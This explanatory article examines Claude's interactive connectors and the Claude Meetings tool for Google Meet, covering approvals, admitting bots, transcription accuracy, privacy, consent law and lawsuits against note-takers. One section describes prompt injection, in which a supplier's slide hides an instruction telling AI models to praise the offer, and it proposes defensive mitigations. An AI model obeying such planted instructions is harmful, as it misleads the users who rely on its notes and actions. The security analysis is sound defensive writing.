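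The retro team could use this to put its action items into Asana. With the Asana board open beside the chat, a team member asks Claude to create a task for each item. Claude proposes the changes, the team member approves them, and the tasks appear on the board. The team member can then move a deadline by hand or ask Claude to do it.

Claude can take only the actions that the app's developer has made available. They differ a lot in how easily people can undo a mistake:

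| Type of action | Example | If Claude gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Filter a chart in Amplitude | Change the filter |
| Editing | Move a deadline in Asana | Move it back, if someone notices |
| Sending | Send a message in Slack | Colleagues may already have read it |
| Redacting | Black out names in a PDF with Adobe | A missed name may reach outsiders |

Anthropic doesn't support purchases through the views in a chat. Users approve Claude's other changes as they do with any connector, but KIberblick points out that people who have permanently allowed an app's actions no longer see the request for approval. For the retro team, that request is the last chance to catch a wrongly chosen owner before a suggestion on the whiteboard, which everyone can see and dispute, becomes an assignment in Asana.

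Interactive connectors use the permissions people gave when they connected the app, so the upgrade adds no new permissions, but organisations that had already allowed all of a connector's tools get the new functions automatically. Administrators can switch off individual tools, for example so that Claude can read Slack but not send messages. KIberblick suggests giving a connector no more write access than a new colleague on probation would get, which seems sensible for any app that holds customer records.

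Connectors can also supply artifacts with data. A user could ask Claude for a project status board that reads tasks from Asana and messages from Slack. Everyone who opens such an artifact has to connect their own apps, even if a colleague shared it with them, so someone without access to a confidential Asana project shouldn't see its tasks on the board. Live sharing in Claude Data, by contrast, is meant to show results to people who can't open the source.

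So far, little evidence shows how much time these features save. Anthropic says its legal team built a review tool in Slack with Claude's help and cut marketing reviews from three days to 24 hours. Vonk notes that Anthropic, the vendor, gives no method or sample size for this claim. The team also built the tool for its own needs, so a company that only opens Asana inside Claude may not see the same results.

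Companies will also want to know what data the other app receives. Anthropic runs the views in a chat in a sealed-off part of the page, and developers have to declare in advance which outside websites their app will contact. But KIberblick found nothing in Anthropic's documentation on what an embedded app receives from the conversation, or on how long anyone stores the data it displays. Asana already stores the tasks, so showing them inside Claude gives it no new data. The chat beside them may be more sensitive, for instance if a manager has asked Claude whether the designer is to blame for the delay.

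## What Claude does on a video call

Claude needs someone to explain what the team wants before it can build a sheet or a board. On a Google Meet call, it can work from what colleagues say to each other. It joins as a participant that everyone on the call can see in the attendee list.

Anthropic explains the tool with the example of a team planning a customer event. Everything in the example goes well. To see where it might not, suppose the team wants to invite 90 customers at about $500 each, or $45,000 in total, and is considering a hotel on May 14. (These details are fictional and not part of Anthropic's example.)

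### Getting Claude into the call, and out of it

According to *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* (Blake, 2026), which is based on Anthropic's setup guide, the organiser prepares by connecting Google Calendar to Claude and adding Claude to the meeting. Alternatively, the auto-join setting makes Claude join a person's scheduled calls without being added each time.

Auto-join is convenient for a team that meets every week, but it brings Claude to calls nobody was thinking of when they switched it on. Blake mentions an option to leave out one-on-one calls. That excludes most conversations about pay or performance, but not a call where a manager tells three people their project is ending. Auto-join presumably relies on the calendar, so Claude would miss a call that colleagues start without scheduling it.

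Claude may then have to wait for the host to let it in. On March 24, Google (2026) announced that hosts would see requests to join a meeting, which it calls "knocking", in two queues. The second queue is for requests that probably need a closer look from the host. Entry is denied by default there, but hosts can always override this.

Google's notice doesn't mention bots. The evidence that they end up in the second queue comes mostly from companies whose own products join calls:

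- Avoma tells its customers that Google applies the label "with potential risks" to any non-human participant that asks to join.
- Airspeed (2026) is slightly more cautious, and says that Google "may" flag all bots this way.
- Rieu, in *Admitting the Bot in Google Meet*, a help page for the meeting recorder Claap, says that most bots go into the second queue.

These companies would like customers to see the warning as routine, but they have no obvious reason to invent a rule that makes their products harder to use. *Google Meet Launches Update to Better Screen Suspicious Bots* (McCann, 2026) also lists automated bots among the requests that Google may flag. So Google Meet does seem to suggest refusing most bots, though Google's own notice confirms only the queue and its default.

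It is less clear whether this happens to Claude. McCann reports that people who are on the invitation or in the host's organisation join the queue for confirmed users. Adding Claude from the calendar might put it on the invitation, and Anthropic's example begins with Claude already on the call. It is safest for the host to assume that Claude will need to be admitted.

To admit Claude, the host opens the People panel and finds it in the second queue, using the three-dot menu beside the warning if necessary. A host who starts presenting straight away could easily miss the request. According to Rieu, Claap's bot can then get stuck in the waiting room or be refused automatically, and the team gets no transcript. There may also be a time limit. Revenue.io, a sales software company, warns in *Using the Meeting Assistant with Google Meets* that Google removes its assistant if the host doesn't admit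 it within ten minutes. If Claude joins in the same way, the event team could discuss the whole budget before anyone notices that Claude isn't taking notes.

Getting Claude out is easier. Blake says people can pause it or remove it from the call, and Google's *External apps are recording Meet meetings* confirms that people can remove an outside app like any other participant. Pausing makes sense for a brief private discussion, such as one about a colleague's performance, but if everyone forgets to resume, the notes will miss any decisions made afterward. Claude can stay for up to eight hours, which is enough for almost any call except perhaps an all-day workshop.

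### From speech to notes

After Claude joins the call and posts a notice in the chat, it follows what people say and what they show on their screens. It saves a transcript, a summary and descriptions of the screens, but no audio.

Notes can go wrong because Claude mishears a word, or because it hears every word and misjudges what the speaker meant. Here are some ways this could happen to the event team:

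| What someone says | What the notes might contain | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "We'd have ninety guests" | 19 guests | Probably, because $45,000 is far too much for 19 people |
| "We can't get the hotel on the 14th" | The hotel is available on May 14 | Probably not |
| "Maybe the 14th, if sales agrees" | Event date: May 14 | Probably not |
| "I can ask the caterer for a price" | Dana will book the caterer | Dana would, if she reads the notes |

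The tentative date is fairly easy to correct, because anyone who doubts the notes can find the "maybe" in the transcript. The misheard "can't" is harder to correct, because the transcript has the same mistake and there is no audio to check. Not keeping audio has advantages for privacy, but here it means the team has to rely on memory or call the hotel.

A human note-taker might interrupt to ask whether the 14th is settled. If Claude asked, it would normally use the chat, where people can overlook the question. The team can reduce the problem by stating its decisions clearly. "We're going with the 14th" is much harder to misread than a discussion in which people gradually stop objecting.

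Instructions may also help. *Claude Meetings* (Chan, 2026), a guide from the transcription company Tactiq, suggests asking Claude to separate suggestions from confirmed commitments and to write "not specified" where a detail is missing. This advice is for people who upload a transcript, but the event team could give Claude the same instructions during the call. The notes might then list May 14 as a suggestion that still needs the sales team's agreement.

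Claude also has to work out who is speaking. Anthropic says that, for now, when someone asks aloud for something from a connected tool, Claude checks each time who is asking. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude to recognize voices well enough to open a person's files. Identifying speakers would be especially hard when three people share one laptop in a meeting room. A mistake in the transcript could then assign Dana's task to the laptop's owner, so it is safer to include a name when offering to do something, as in "Dana will ask the caterer".

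Anthropic doesn't say how detailed the screen descriptions are. If someone briefly shows a spreadsheet of last year's guests, the description could include the names or just the fact that there was a guest list. People who want Claude to use a figure from the screen should probably read it aloud or put it in the document.

Neither Blake nor Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*, says which languages Claude can follow. Teams that don't meet in English or that switch between languages should try Claude on an unimportant call first.

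### Asking what last year's event cost

People can ask Claude a question aloud or type it in the meeting chat. By default Claude answers in writing, so it doesn't talk over anyone, and an unwanted answer does little more than distract the people who read it. In Anthropic's example, people address Claude by name, which could be awkward for a team with a colleague called Claude.

People might not see a written answer in time. If someone asks about the hotel's cancellation terms and the reply appears after the conversation has moved on to catering, "free until 30 days before" could look like the caterer's terms. A presenter may not have the chat open at all. It would help if Claude repeated the question in its answer, and the team can ask it to.

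In Anthropic's example, the team is discussing the budget when someone asks what last year's event cost. Claude asks that person for approval to look it up, then posts the figure in the chat and compares it with the current plan. This is probably the most useful moment in the example, because without Claude somebody would have to search for the figure while the others waited, or promise to send it later.

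It also lets Claude choose which of last year's figures to use, and the team may not know there was a choice. Suppose last year's files contain a budget of $40,000 and a final cost of $50,000. This year's $45,000 plan is 12.5% above that budget but 10% below the final cost. If Claude finds only the budget and reports that last year's event cost $40,000, the team might drop ten guests to match it, even though the plan was already cheaper than last year's event.

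The arithmetic would look correct to everyone on the call, so they would have to ask which file the figure came from and whether it was the planned or the actual cost. Asking takes a few seconds and is worth doing for any number that is about to change a decision.

The answer can also depend on who asks, because Claude searches the tools that person has connected. It might find the final invoices when the finance manager asks, but only an old slide deck when a new colleague does. It helps if the person with the right files asks the question. Typing may also be faster than speaking, because permission to use a person's tools normally carries over to later typed questions, while spoken questions need a new confirmation for now.

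### Starting the plan before the call ends

Earlier in the example, a team member asks Claude aloud to turn the discussion so far into a document, which colleagues on the invitation can edit during the call. When the conversation turns to timing, someone asks for a whiteboard, and the team works on the schedule alongside the document.

This goes further than taking notes, because the team can correct the plan while everyone who knows the details is present. If the document wrongly lists the hotel as booked, the person who called the hotel can fix it immediately. Anyone editing may miss some of the discussion, though. On a small call, one person watching the document is probably enough.

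The document also depends on when someone asks for it. Five minutes into the call, the team may have mentioned only one hotel, so the document will include only that one. A written plan tends to look more settled than the conversation it came from, and people may start filling in details around that hotel instead of considering others. A team that is still looking for ideas could ask for a list of options first and a plan later.

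Changes are the other difficulty. Say the team wants to send the invitations six weeks before the event. For May 14, Claude would put them on the whiteboard at April 2. Then somebody learns that the hotel is free only on May 21, and the team moves the event by a week. The invitations should now go out on April 9, and three items contain a date that may need changing:

- The document has the date of the event.
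- The whiteboard has the date of the event and every deadline that depends on it.
- The notes may have both dates, since the team discussed both.

Claude can carry context from one artifact to another, so it can probably correct all three if someone asks. Anthropic's example doesn't include a change of plan, and a correction in the document may not reach the whiteboard without a request. A colleague working only from an outdated whiteboard would send 90 customers the wrong date.

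### The recap and the meeting page

Before the meeting ends, someone asks Claude to share a recap with the team. This is the best time to catch a mistake, because everyone who can correct it is still there. Reading the decisions and tasks aloud would take about a minute, and Dana could point out that she only offered to ask for a price. But the recap can't include what people say afterwards, and people often remember one more thing as a call ends.

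After the call, invited colleagues in the organisation get a recap email, according to Blake. It links to the meeting page in Claude, which holds the transcript, summary, action items, plan and whiteboard. Invited colleagues can edit what Claude made and share the page with others in the organisation. Because access depends on the invitation, someone who was invited but missed the call can read everything, while a colleague who joined through a forwarded link may have to ask for access.

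A colleague who missed the call benefits most from the page but is also the easiest to mislead. People who were on the call may remember that May 14 was only a suggestion, but someone who reads "Event date: May 14" the next morning has no reason to doubt it and might book a flight.

People can also ask Claude about past meetings they attended. This should work well for anything said clearly, such as who offered to contact the caterer. It will work less well for reasons. If the team rejected a museum because last year's event there was a disaster, but all anyone said was "not the museum again", Claude can report the rejection but can only guess at the reason.

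For anything important, it's better to ask for the exact words and the speaker than for a summary. Chan recommends a similar request for Tactiq transcripts, with timestamps and links to the source. A quotation would show that the date came with a "maybe", but not that Claude misheard "can't" as "can".

When a plan changes over several calls, Claude may give an outdated answer. If the first meeting page has the event on May 14 and the next has it on May 21, Claude's answer to "When is the event?" may depend on which page it looks at. The team should keep the current date in the plan and treat the older pages as a record of what people said at the time.

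Anthropic also plans to let teams send transcripts to other meeting tools, including Gong, Granola, Fireflies.ai and Otter. Sugue also lists Plaud. This will suit a sales team that already keeps its calls in Gong. But the other tool receives a copy of the transcript, so a team that finds a mistake on the meeting page may have to correct it in both places.

### Tools that transcribe without joining

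Claude could have helped with much of this without appearing on the call. Tactiq transcribes a call in the browser of one person who is on it, and a connector lets Claude search the results. Chan compares the two products. Tactiq sells one of them, so it's natural that the comparison dwells on what Claude Meetings can't do, but the basic differences aren't in dispute:

| | Claude Meetings | Tactiq |
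|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Google Meet | Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams |
| How it follows the call | Joins as a participant | Transcribes in one user's browser |
| Can others see it in the list of attendees? | Yes | No |
| Does the host have to admit it? | Probably, in some cases | No |
| What Claude can do | Answer and start work during the call | Use the transcript through a connector |

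A transcription tool in the browser avoids queues and refusals. It also works on a customer's Zoom call, which Claude can't join for now. Someone who just wants a transcript for personal use has little reason to add another participant to the meeting.

The event team is better off with Claude as a participant, because everyone can question it and see its answers, and everyone on the invitation can open the plan during the call. Claude also doesn't depend on one colleague's computer, whereas a transcript that depends on one person's browser is likely to stop if that person loses their connection or leaves early.

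The other difference is how easily people on the call can tell that it is being transcribed. When Claude is in the list of attendees, someone who joins late can see it there even if they never read the notice in the chat. When a colleague transcribes the call in their browser, the list shows only people, so the others rely on the colleague or a notice from the tool to find out. The person taking notes may like not having a bot on the call, but the people speaking might not.

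Google is also shutting down its Meet Media API on January 15, 2027, according to an October notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Google Meet Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An API lets one program use another, and this one gives approved developers direct access to a call's live audio and video. Google recommends another API for services such as summaries after a call, but that is little help to a company that wants its AI to respond during the call. Anthropic hasn't said which technical method Claude uses. Once the Media API is gone, outside companies that want to follow a Google Meet call live will mostly have to send a participant or listen through a user's computer.

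## Consent, privacy and permissions on calls

People on a Google Meet call can see Claude in the list of attendees, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to its being there. Anthropic limits which calls Claude joins by default, and Claude asks people before it opens their files. The customer is responsible for making sure that everyone agrees to be transcribed.

### Which calls Claude joins, and what it keeps

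The rules in Anthropic's launch post depend on whether the call includes an outside guest, meaning a person who doesn't belong to the organisation that uses Claude:

| | Colleagues only | Outside guest, default setting | Outside guest, if an administrator allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Claude take part? | Yes | No, and it leaves if a guest joins partway through | Yes |
| Does it post a notice in the chat? | Yes | Only if it joined before the guest | Yes |
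| Does it reply in the chat? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the notes and transcript include what guests say? | No guests | Not once Claude has left | Yes |

The default is cautious, but it rules out some of the calls where notes are most useful, such as a first meeting with a customer. Many administrators will probably change it for that reason.

Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude recognises an outsider. Presumably it compares the accounts on the invitation and on the call with the organisation's own. If so, a client who joins on the same laptop as an employee wouldn't count as a guest, and Claude would stay and transcribe both of them.

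Claude saves a transcript, a summary and screen descriptions but no audio, so nobody can replay a person's voice. A transcript is still a detailed record, and it's much easier to search and forward than a recording.

Invited colleagues can share the meeting page, but Blake says it stays within the organisation, so a guest from outside can't check their own words in the transcript. Colleagues can also edit "what Claude made", though it isn't clear whether this includes the transcript. If it does, the transcript is weaker evidence in a dispute about who said what.

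The launch post doesn't say how long Anthropic keeps a transcript, how a customer deletes one, or whether Anthropic trains its models on it. Sugue reports that organisations with zero data retention can't use the beta, which suggests that the tool depends on Anthropic storing what it collects.

In 2025, Anthropic's terms for business customers, including those on Team and Enterprise, barred it from training models on their content. Those terms probably cover meeting transcripts too, but a company that cares about this should get the answer in writing. It should also ask what deleting a meeting page removes, because that wouldn't remove a copy someone had pasted into an email or sent to another meeting tool.

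### A salary in the meeting chat

Once a person allows Claude to use their connected tools, that permission carries over to later typed requests, but for now Claude asks again for each spoken request.

Suppose Ruth, a company's head of HR, is on a call with four colleagues about next year's hiring. She asks aloud what the designer earns, and Claude asks her to confirm the request. After she confirms, Claude looks up the salary in the HR system and posts "$96,000" in the chat.

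Claude has followed every rule. Ruth is entitled to see the figure, she approved the search, and Claude didn't open anybody else's files. But her permission controls where Claude looks, not who reads the answer. Everyone on a call can see an answer posted in its chat, so four people who couldn't have opened the HR system now know what the designer earns.

Less obvious questions can reveal the same thing. If Ruth asks for the combined pay of the company's two designers and the answer is $200,000, a designer on the call who earns $104,000 can work out that the other earns $96,000.

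Typing the question would be slightly riskier for Ruth than asking it aloud, because Claude can answer a typed question without stopping if she has said yes before. When she asks aloud, Claude has her confirm each time to establish who is speaking, which also gives her a moment to reconsider. Anthropic says this applies "for now", so Claude may stop asking once it is better at recognising speakers. A reminder that five people will see the answer would be more useful here, but Anthropic doesn't mention one.

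The confirmation does help if a colleague in Ruth's office asks the question near her microphone and Claude mistakes the voice for hers. Ruth would then get a request to approve a search she never asked for, and could refuse it. This works only if she reads the request before approving it, and people who approve several an hour may stop reading them.

Ruth's best option is to look up the salary in an ordinary chat with Claude, outside the meeting. She also shouldn't show the HR system on her screen while Claude is on the call. The screen description could include the figure, and then colleagues who were invited but missed the call could read it on the meeting page.

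### Words that act as instructions

Claude has to work out which of the words it receives on a call are requests. "Start a doc for this plan" is a request if a team member says it to Claude, but not if it appears on a slide about how to use AI tools. Security researchers call it prompt injection when outside material gets an AI to do something its user didn't ask for. Someone can do this deliberately by writing or saying something meant for the AI.

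A supplier's slide might include an instruction in small print for AI assistants to describe the offer as the best value. People watching the presentation could easily miss it. If Claude followed the instruction, its notes would recommend the supplier, and a manager who read them the next day might think the team had reached that view.

Connected tools can cause worse problems than biased notes, because some of them can change things. Anthropic's page *Zoom for Claude*, for instance, lists actions for creating, updating and deleting meetings. A person who has given Claude broad permissions has more to lose if it mistakes someone else's words for theirs.

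Several of the rules for calls limit this risk, whether or not Anthropic designed them for it:

- Keeping Claude off calls with outsiders removes the people most likely to try it.
- On calls where an administrator allows guests, Claude doesn't reply in the chat, so a guest can't ask it for the company's figures and read the answer there.
- Claude needs a fresh confirmation before it acts on a spoken request that uses someone's tools.

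None of these covers everything. An employee on an internal call can share a web page or a contract that an outsider wrote. The text also stays in the record. If Claude reads the transcript a week later to answer a question about the meeting, it will read that text again, perhaps when the person asking has more tools connected.

Anthropic doesn't discuss this risk in the security and privacy part of its launch post, and gives no figure for how often Claude resists such instructions on a call. On its connector pages, it tells people to use only connectors from developers they trust, but that doesn't help much if Claude misunderstands who is giving it instructions.

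AI companies train their models to ignore hostile instructions, and the models have become better at it, but no known method stops every such instruction. So it makes sense to refuse any approval request that doesn't match something a person on the call just asked for. Administrators can also switch off actions that send or delete things. After a supplier's presentation, someone who attended should check any recommendation in the notes.

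### A guest who never reads the notice

Some guests won't know Claude is on the call. Suppose an administrator has allowed calls with outside guests, and the team planning the customer event invites Luis, a caterer. Luis dials in by phone, so he can't see the attendee list or the chat. He offers $70 a head and asks the team to keep the price quiet because his other clients pay more.

Claude adds this to the transcript. Everyone at the company who was invited can read it and share the page with colleagues who have never heard of Luis. Luis can't open the page, correct a mistake or delete anything. If he finds out, he has to ask the event team for help.

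A guest on a computer is only somewhat better off. Someone who joins ten minutes late may not see earlier chat messages, depending on the organisation's chat settings, and would have to check the attendee list to find Claude. A guest can object in the chat, but Claude won't reply there on a call with guests, so a person has to notice the message.

Anthropic asks for more than a notice. Before adding Claude or turning on auto-join, customers should "make sure everyone on your calls is OK with being transcribed". The event team didn't do this, but it could have asked Luis aloud when he joined whether he minded Claude transcribing the call. A spoken question works for someone on a phone, and if Luis had agreed, the transcript would include his answer.

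Auto-join makes the rule harder to follow. A line in every calendar invitation would help, although people who join through a forwarded link might never see it.

### Whose consent the law requires

Whether Luis could sue depends largely on where he is. US federal law generally allows a call to be recorded if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. Most states have a similar rule, but about a dozen, including California, require everyone on the call to consent, at least for confidential conversations.

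The California Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, and people now use it to sue AI companies. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes the three provisions that matter most. Section 631 prohibits intercepting communications in transit without authorisation. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications unless all parties consent, and Section 632.7 does the same for certain calls on mobile and cordless phones. People can claim $5,000 per violation, so claims in a lawsuit covering thousands of violations can total millions of dollars.

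A company can't avoid this law just by being in another state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to calls with California clients that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia. If the event team is in Texas, where one party's consent is enough, and Luis is in California, the team should assume it needs his consent.

Federal law also has an exception to one-party consent, which doesn't protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). The law firm MoFo explains that the plaintiffs in the Otter.ai case argue Otter had such a purpose because it used people's conversations to train its own models. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg doubts that a similar claim against Granola, another maker of note-taking software, will succeed under this exception.

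The courts also have to decide what kind of thing an AI note-taker is. If it is merely a tool that a participant uses, like a tape recorder, no outsider has listened in. If the company behind it counts as a separate party, it may need everyone's consent under California law. Judges have used two tests:

- Under the "extension" approach, the company counts as a third party only if it actually uses the conversation for its own purposes.
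- Under the "capability" approach, it is enough that the company could do so.

In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston chose the capability approach in a case about an AI system that takes phone orders for restaurants (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). A later ruling used the same approach against Invoca, a company that analyses calls, in line with two other decisions by federal courts in California (Holland & Knight, 2026).

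A contract that forbids Anthropic to use Claude Meetings transcripts for its own purposes would help it argue that Claude is only the customer's tool. Without such a contract, a court that follows the capability approach might treat Anthropic as a third party even if it never trained a model on a call.

In January 2026, however, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed one such suit, against the phone company RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. The plaintiff had relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, and the judge found that the Act's exception for the ordinary course of business applied.

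In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for processing personal data, which includes a transcript of what named people said. Consent is one of six legal bases. A company could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping notes of a project meeting, if this doesn't override the interests of the people on the call. *Explicit consent in meetings*, a help page for Cisco's video-call service Webex, simplifies this a lot by giving the GDPR as an example of a law that requires organisations to ask for explicit consent.

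If a company does rely on consent, people must give it freely and through a clear action, so staying silent after a notice doesn't count. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, which makes consent an unreliable basis for a call between a manager and a team.

Whatever basis it chooses, the company has to tell people how long it will keep their data, or how it will decide. That is hard to do for Claude Meetings if the company doesn't know how long Anthropic keeps a transcript.

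### The lawsuits against note-taking companies

The case most relevant to Claude Meetings is against Otter.ai, whose note-taker also joins video calls. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025) reported the first complaint in August 2025. Justin Brewer, a Californian, alleged that Otter takes part in meetings as a third party and doesn't get sufficient consent from the people it transcribes. The court later combined his suit with others.

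On August 13, 2026, MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* reported that Judge Eumi Lee had refused to dismiss the case. Lee found it plausible that the plaintiffs had suffered an injury when Otter recorded, transcribed and kept their private conversations without consent. The main claims under federal and California wiretapping law can proceed, as can a claim under Illinois's law on biometric data, such as voiceprints.

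Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims against Otter, though the plaintiffs may rewrite them. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that several plaintiffs hadn't shown they could reasonably expect privacy. This could matter for Claude too, since someone who has read a clear notice can hardly claim to have expected a private conversation.

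The ruling doesn't establish that Otter broke the law, because at this stage a judge only decides whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, says the case is still in its early stages, but notes that the ruling makes it possible to treat Otter as a third-party eavesdropper.

Other suits concern different ways of listening:

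| Company | Main allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | Transcribed people without their consent and used their conversations for training | Main claims continuing after the August 2026 ruling |
| Fireflies.ai | Collected voiceprints from people on calls without their written consent | Filed in Illinois in December 2025; progress since then unclear |
| Granola | Transcribed calls from the user's computer, where others couldn't see it | Pending in October 2026 |
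| Google | Turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default | Dismissed in July 2026; plaintiffs have since filed a new version |

The plaintiff in the Fireflies.ai suit says the company's note-taker joined a meeting she attended, although she had no account and had never agreed to its terms. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude makes voiceprints to tell speakers apart. The repeated confirmations suggest that Claude doesn't rely on voiceprints to identify people, but a company with staff in Illinois should ask Anthropic.

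Granola is the clearest contrast with Claude. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiffs suing Granola allege that it advertises the absence of a visible bot as an advantage, and they argue that people who don't know about a note-taker can't consent to it. Granola offers a message in the meeting chat and a visible mark on the user's video, but its customers decide whether to turn them on. Claude's notice and its place in the list of attendees don't depend on the customer turning them on.

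Claude's visibility on calls should put Anthropic in a stronger position than Granola, but it may not be enough on its own. Otter's note-taker can also appear as a participant, and the main claims against Otter survived. The judge in the Google case dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. People whose words are in a saved transcript would have less trouble identifying such information.

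### Does a notice count as consent?

Courts in the United States accept that people can sometimes consent through their behaviour, for example by staying on a call after hearing that someone is recording it. Claude's notice could support this kind of consent. But the argument depends on the person having seen and understood the notice, so it's weak for someone who arrives late and very weak for a guest like Luis who dials in from a phone.

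A notice can also leave out something important. In a suit against SoundHound, which makes AI voice agents, the plaintiff had heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this didn't tell her an AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. By that reasoning, a message that Claude is taking notes would be less useful than one that also explained who can read the transcript and what Anthropic may do with it.

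Webex's *Require explicit consent before meeting attendees are recorded* distinguishes implicit consent, where people see or hear a notification and don't have to respond, from explicit consent, where they have to agree. By this definition, Claude's notice can produce only implicit consent. Anthropic's advice to check that everyone is OK with being transcribed is closer to asking for explicit consent, but the product doesn't enforce it.

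On May 5, 2026, Google announced a setting for its own tools that requires participants to actively agree before Google Meet starts a recording, a transcript or notes by Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The setting is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for everyone or for particular groups. It covers only supported devices, and some Google plans include consent for recordings but not for notes.

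In a June 17 update to *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026), Google said it had paused the feature to improve it and expected to resume within weeks. It may well have done so since, but an administrator should check that the setting is available before relying on it.

The setting's options cover Google's own features, so turning it on probably wouldn't require anyone to consent to Claude. A company could then have a strict consent rule for Gemini's notes on a call where only a chat message tells people about Claude's.

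What happens to people who say no differs from one product to another:

| Product | Do people have to agree? | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Meetings | No | Someone has to pause or remove Claude, or the person leaves |
| Google Meet, with the setting on | Yes, on supported devices | The person has to leave, or can stay by stopping the feature for everyone |
| Webex, with the setting on | Yes | The person can listen but not take a full part |
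| Granola | No | The customer decides |

Google Meet administrators choose whether a participant who refuses consent can stop the feature or is removed from the call, according to Google's *Manage participant consent for Meet features*. A company that has to keep records of its calls might not accept letting any participant stop the feature. Removing people who refuse keeps the record complete, but an employee who must accept the transcript or miss the meeting is not very free to refuse.

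A team using Claude can offer something close to the veto without a software setting. The host can ask at the start whether anyone objects, remove Claude if somebody does, and have a person take the notes. Asking in the invitation and letting people reply privately is better still, because a junior employee may not want to object in front of the boss.

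## How accurate AI meeting notes are, and whether they save time

Nobody has published an independent test of Claude Meetings, and Anthropic gave no accuracy figure when it opened the beta. Researchers' tests of similar tools give a rough idea of where Claude's notes are most likely to go wrong. A meeting tool can make different kinds of errors in transcribing speech, identifying who spoke, and picking out what mattered.

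### Mishearing the words

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. Researchers count the words that the system got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words people said. Suppose someone on the team planning the customer event says "We can't get the hotel on the 14th", and the transcript has "can" instead of "can't". That is one error in eight words, or 12.5%. Leaving out the first "the" would also give an error rate of 12.5%, although it wouldn't change the meaning.

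A low error rate doesn't guarantee usable notes. Names and technical terms are a particular problem because they are a small share of what people say but often the words a reader needs. A system could get 98% of the words right and still misspell a hotel's name every time.

Microphone distance matters less than one might expect. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared clean recordings of 100 sentences with the same sentences picked up by a distant microphone in a quiet room. The distance added less than 3 percentage points of error for Google's Gemini, 4 to 6 points for Zoom's system and 8 to 10 points for Qwen, a Chinese model.

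People talking at the same time causes many more errors. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on almost 33 hours of recordings, mainly in Chinese and English, including meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and conversations in cars. The systems' word error rates ranged from 22% to 40%. When other voices covered at least half of what someone said, the error rate for the words themselves was 27 to 39 points higher than for uninterrupted speech.

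These recordings were deliberately difficult, with overlapping speech about 22% of the time. Ordinary meetings seem to have far less. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports overlap in roughly 3.2% of real meeting audio. Its recogniser left out close to 40% of the words in overlapping passages, which would be a little over 1% of the words in a whole meeting.

That 1% may matter more than it sounds. The Greek-English system recovered only about 18% of the words from one of the two speakers. If Dana says "no, that's the old price" while a colleague is still talking, the transcript could easily include the old price but not Dana's objection.

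Evidence on accents and dialects is older. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognition systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Both rates are surely lower today, but it's less clear that the gap has closed. A team can check its own notes for a similar gap by seeing whether Claude keeps misquoting the same colleagues.

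### Crediting the wrong person

A transcript can have every word right and still attribute one person's promise to someone else. In the passages of overlapping speech that He and colleagues studied, the systems detected 71% to 93% of the speech but attributed only 31% to 63% of it to the right person.

All seven systems confused similar voices more often than dissimilar ones. They also credited a larger share of utterances to the wrong speaker within half a second of a change of speaker, by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, although they got the words right about as often as elsewhere. This is a problem for action items, because people often accept a task with a quick "I'll do it" straight after someone else's question.

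Having more people in a meeting also makes it harder to record who said what. The systems in *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) counted the speakers in a conversation correctly between 72% and 86% of the time. A system that counts four people when there were five has to attribute the fifth person's words to someone else or leave them out.

Claude may have an easier job than most of these systems. People on a video call usually join from their own accounts with their own microphones, so a tool that receives each person's audio separately doesn't have to tell voices apart. The system with the best count in *Who Spoke What When?* also used several audio channels. Whether Claude gets separate audio from Google Meet isn't public. Separate audio wouldn't help when several colleagues share a laptop.

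### What summaries add and leave out

The most relevant study of summaries is *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026), from Cisco, whose Webex service competes with Google Meet. It tested how well AI models summarised the transcripts of 114 meetings. Two other AI models drafted a reference list of the points and decisions in each meeting, and two AI judges compared each summary with that list.

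The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, summarised 56 of the meetings in a later round. For the 22 internal company meetings among them, its summaries covered 92% of the points on the reference lists, and the judges considered 74.5% of its claims accurate. These results are the most trustworthy part of the study because people had checked the reference lists for those 22 meetings.

An internal meeting had about 36 points on average, so a summary that covers 92% of them misses about three. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. In the main test, which used three earlier models, the judges marked about 9,700 claims as inaccurate, labelling 58% of these as unsupported by the reference list and 33% as invented. But a claim that isn't on the list can still be true, since a summary may include more detail than the list does.

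Zhong and colleagues also tried a second scoring method, in which a judge rates the whole summary at once. On the internal meetings, GPT-5.1 scored 70% for accuracy with the first method and 98% with the second. The first method is probably too strict and the second too generous. Accuracy figures for two meeting tools may therefore not be comparable if the vendors scored them differently.

The three models in the main test also show a trade-off between leaving things out and putting too much in:

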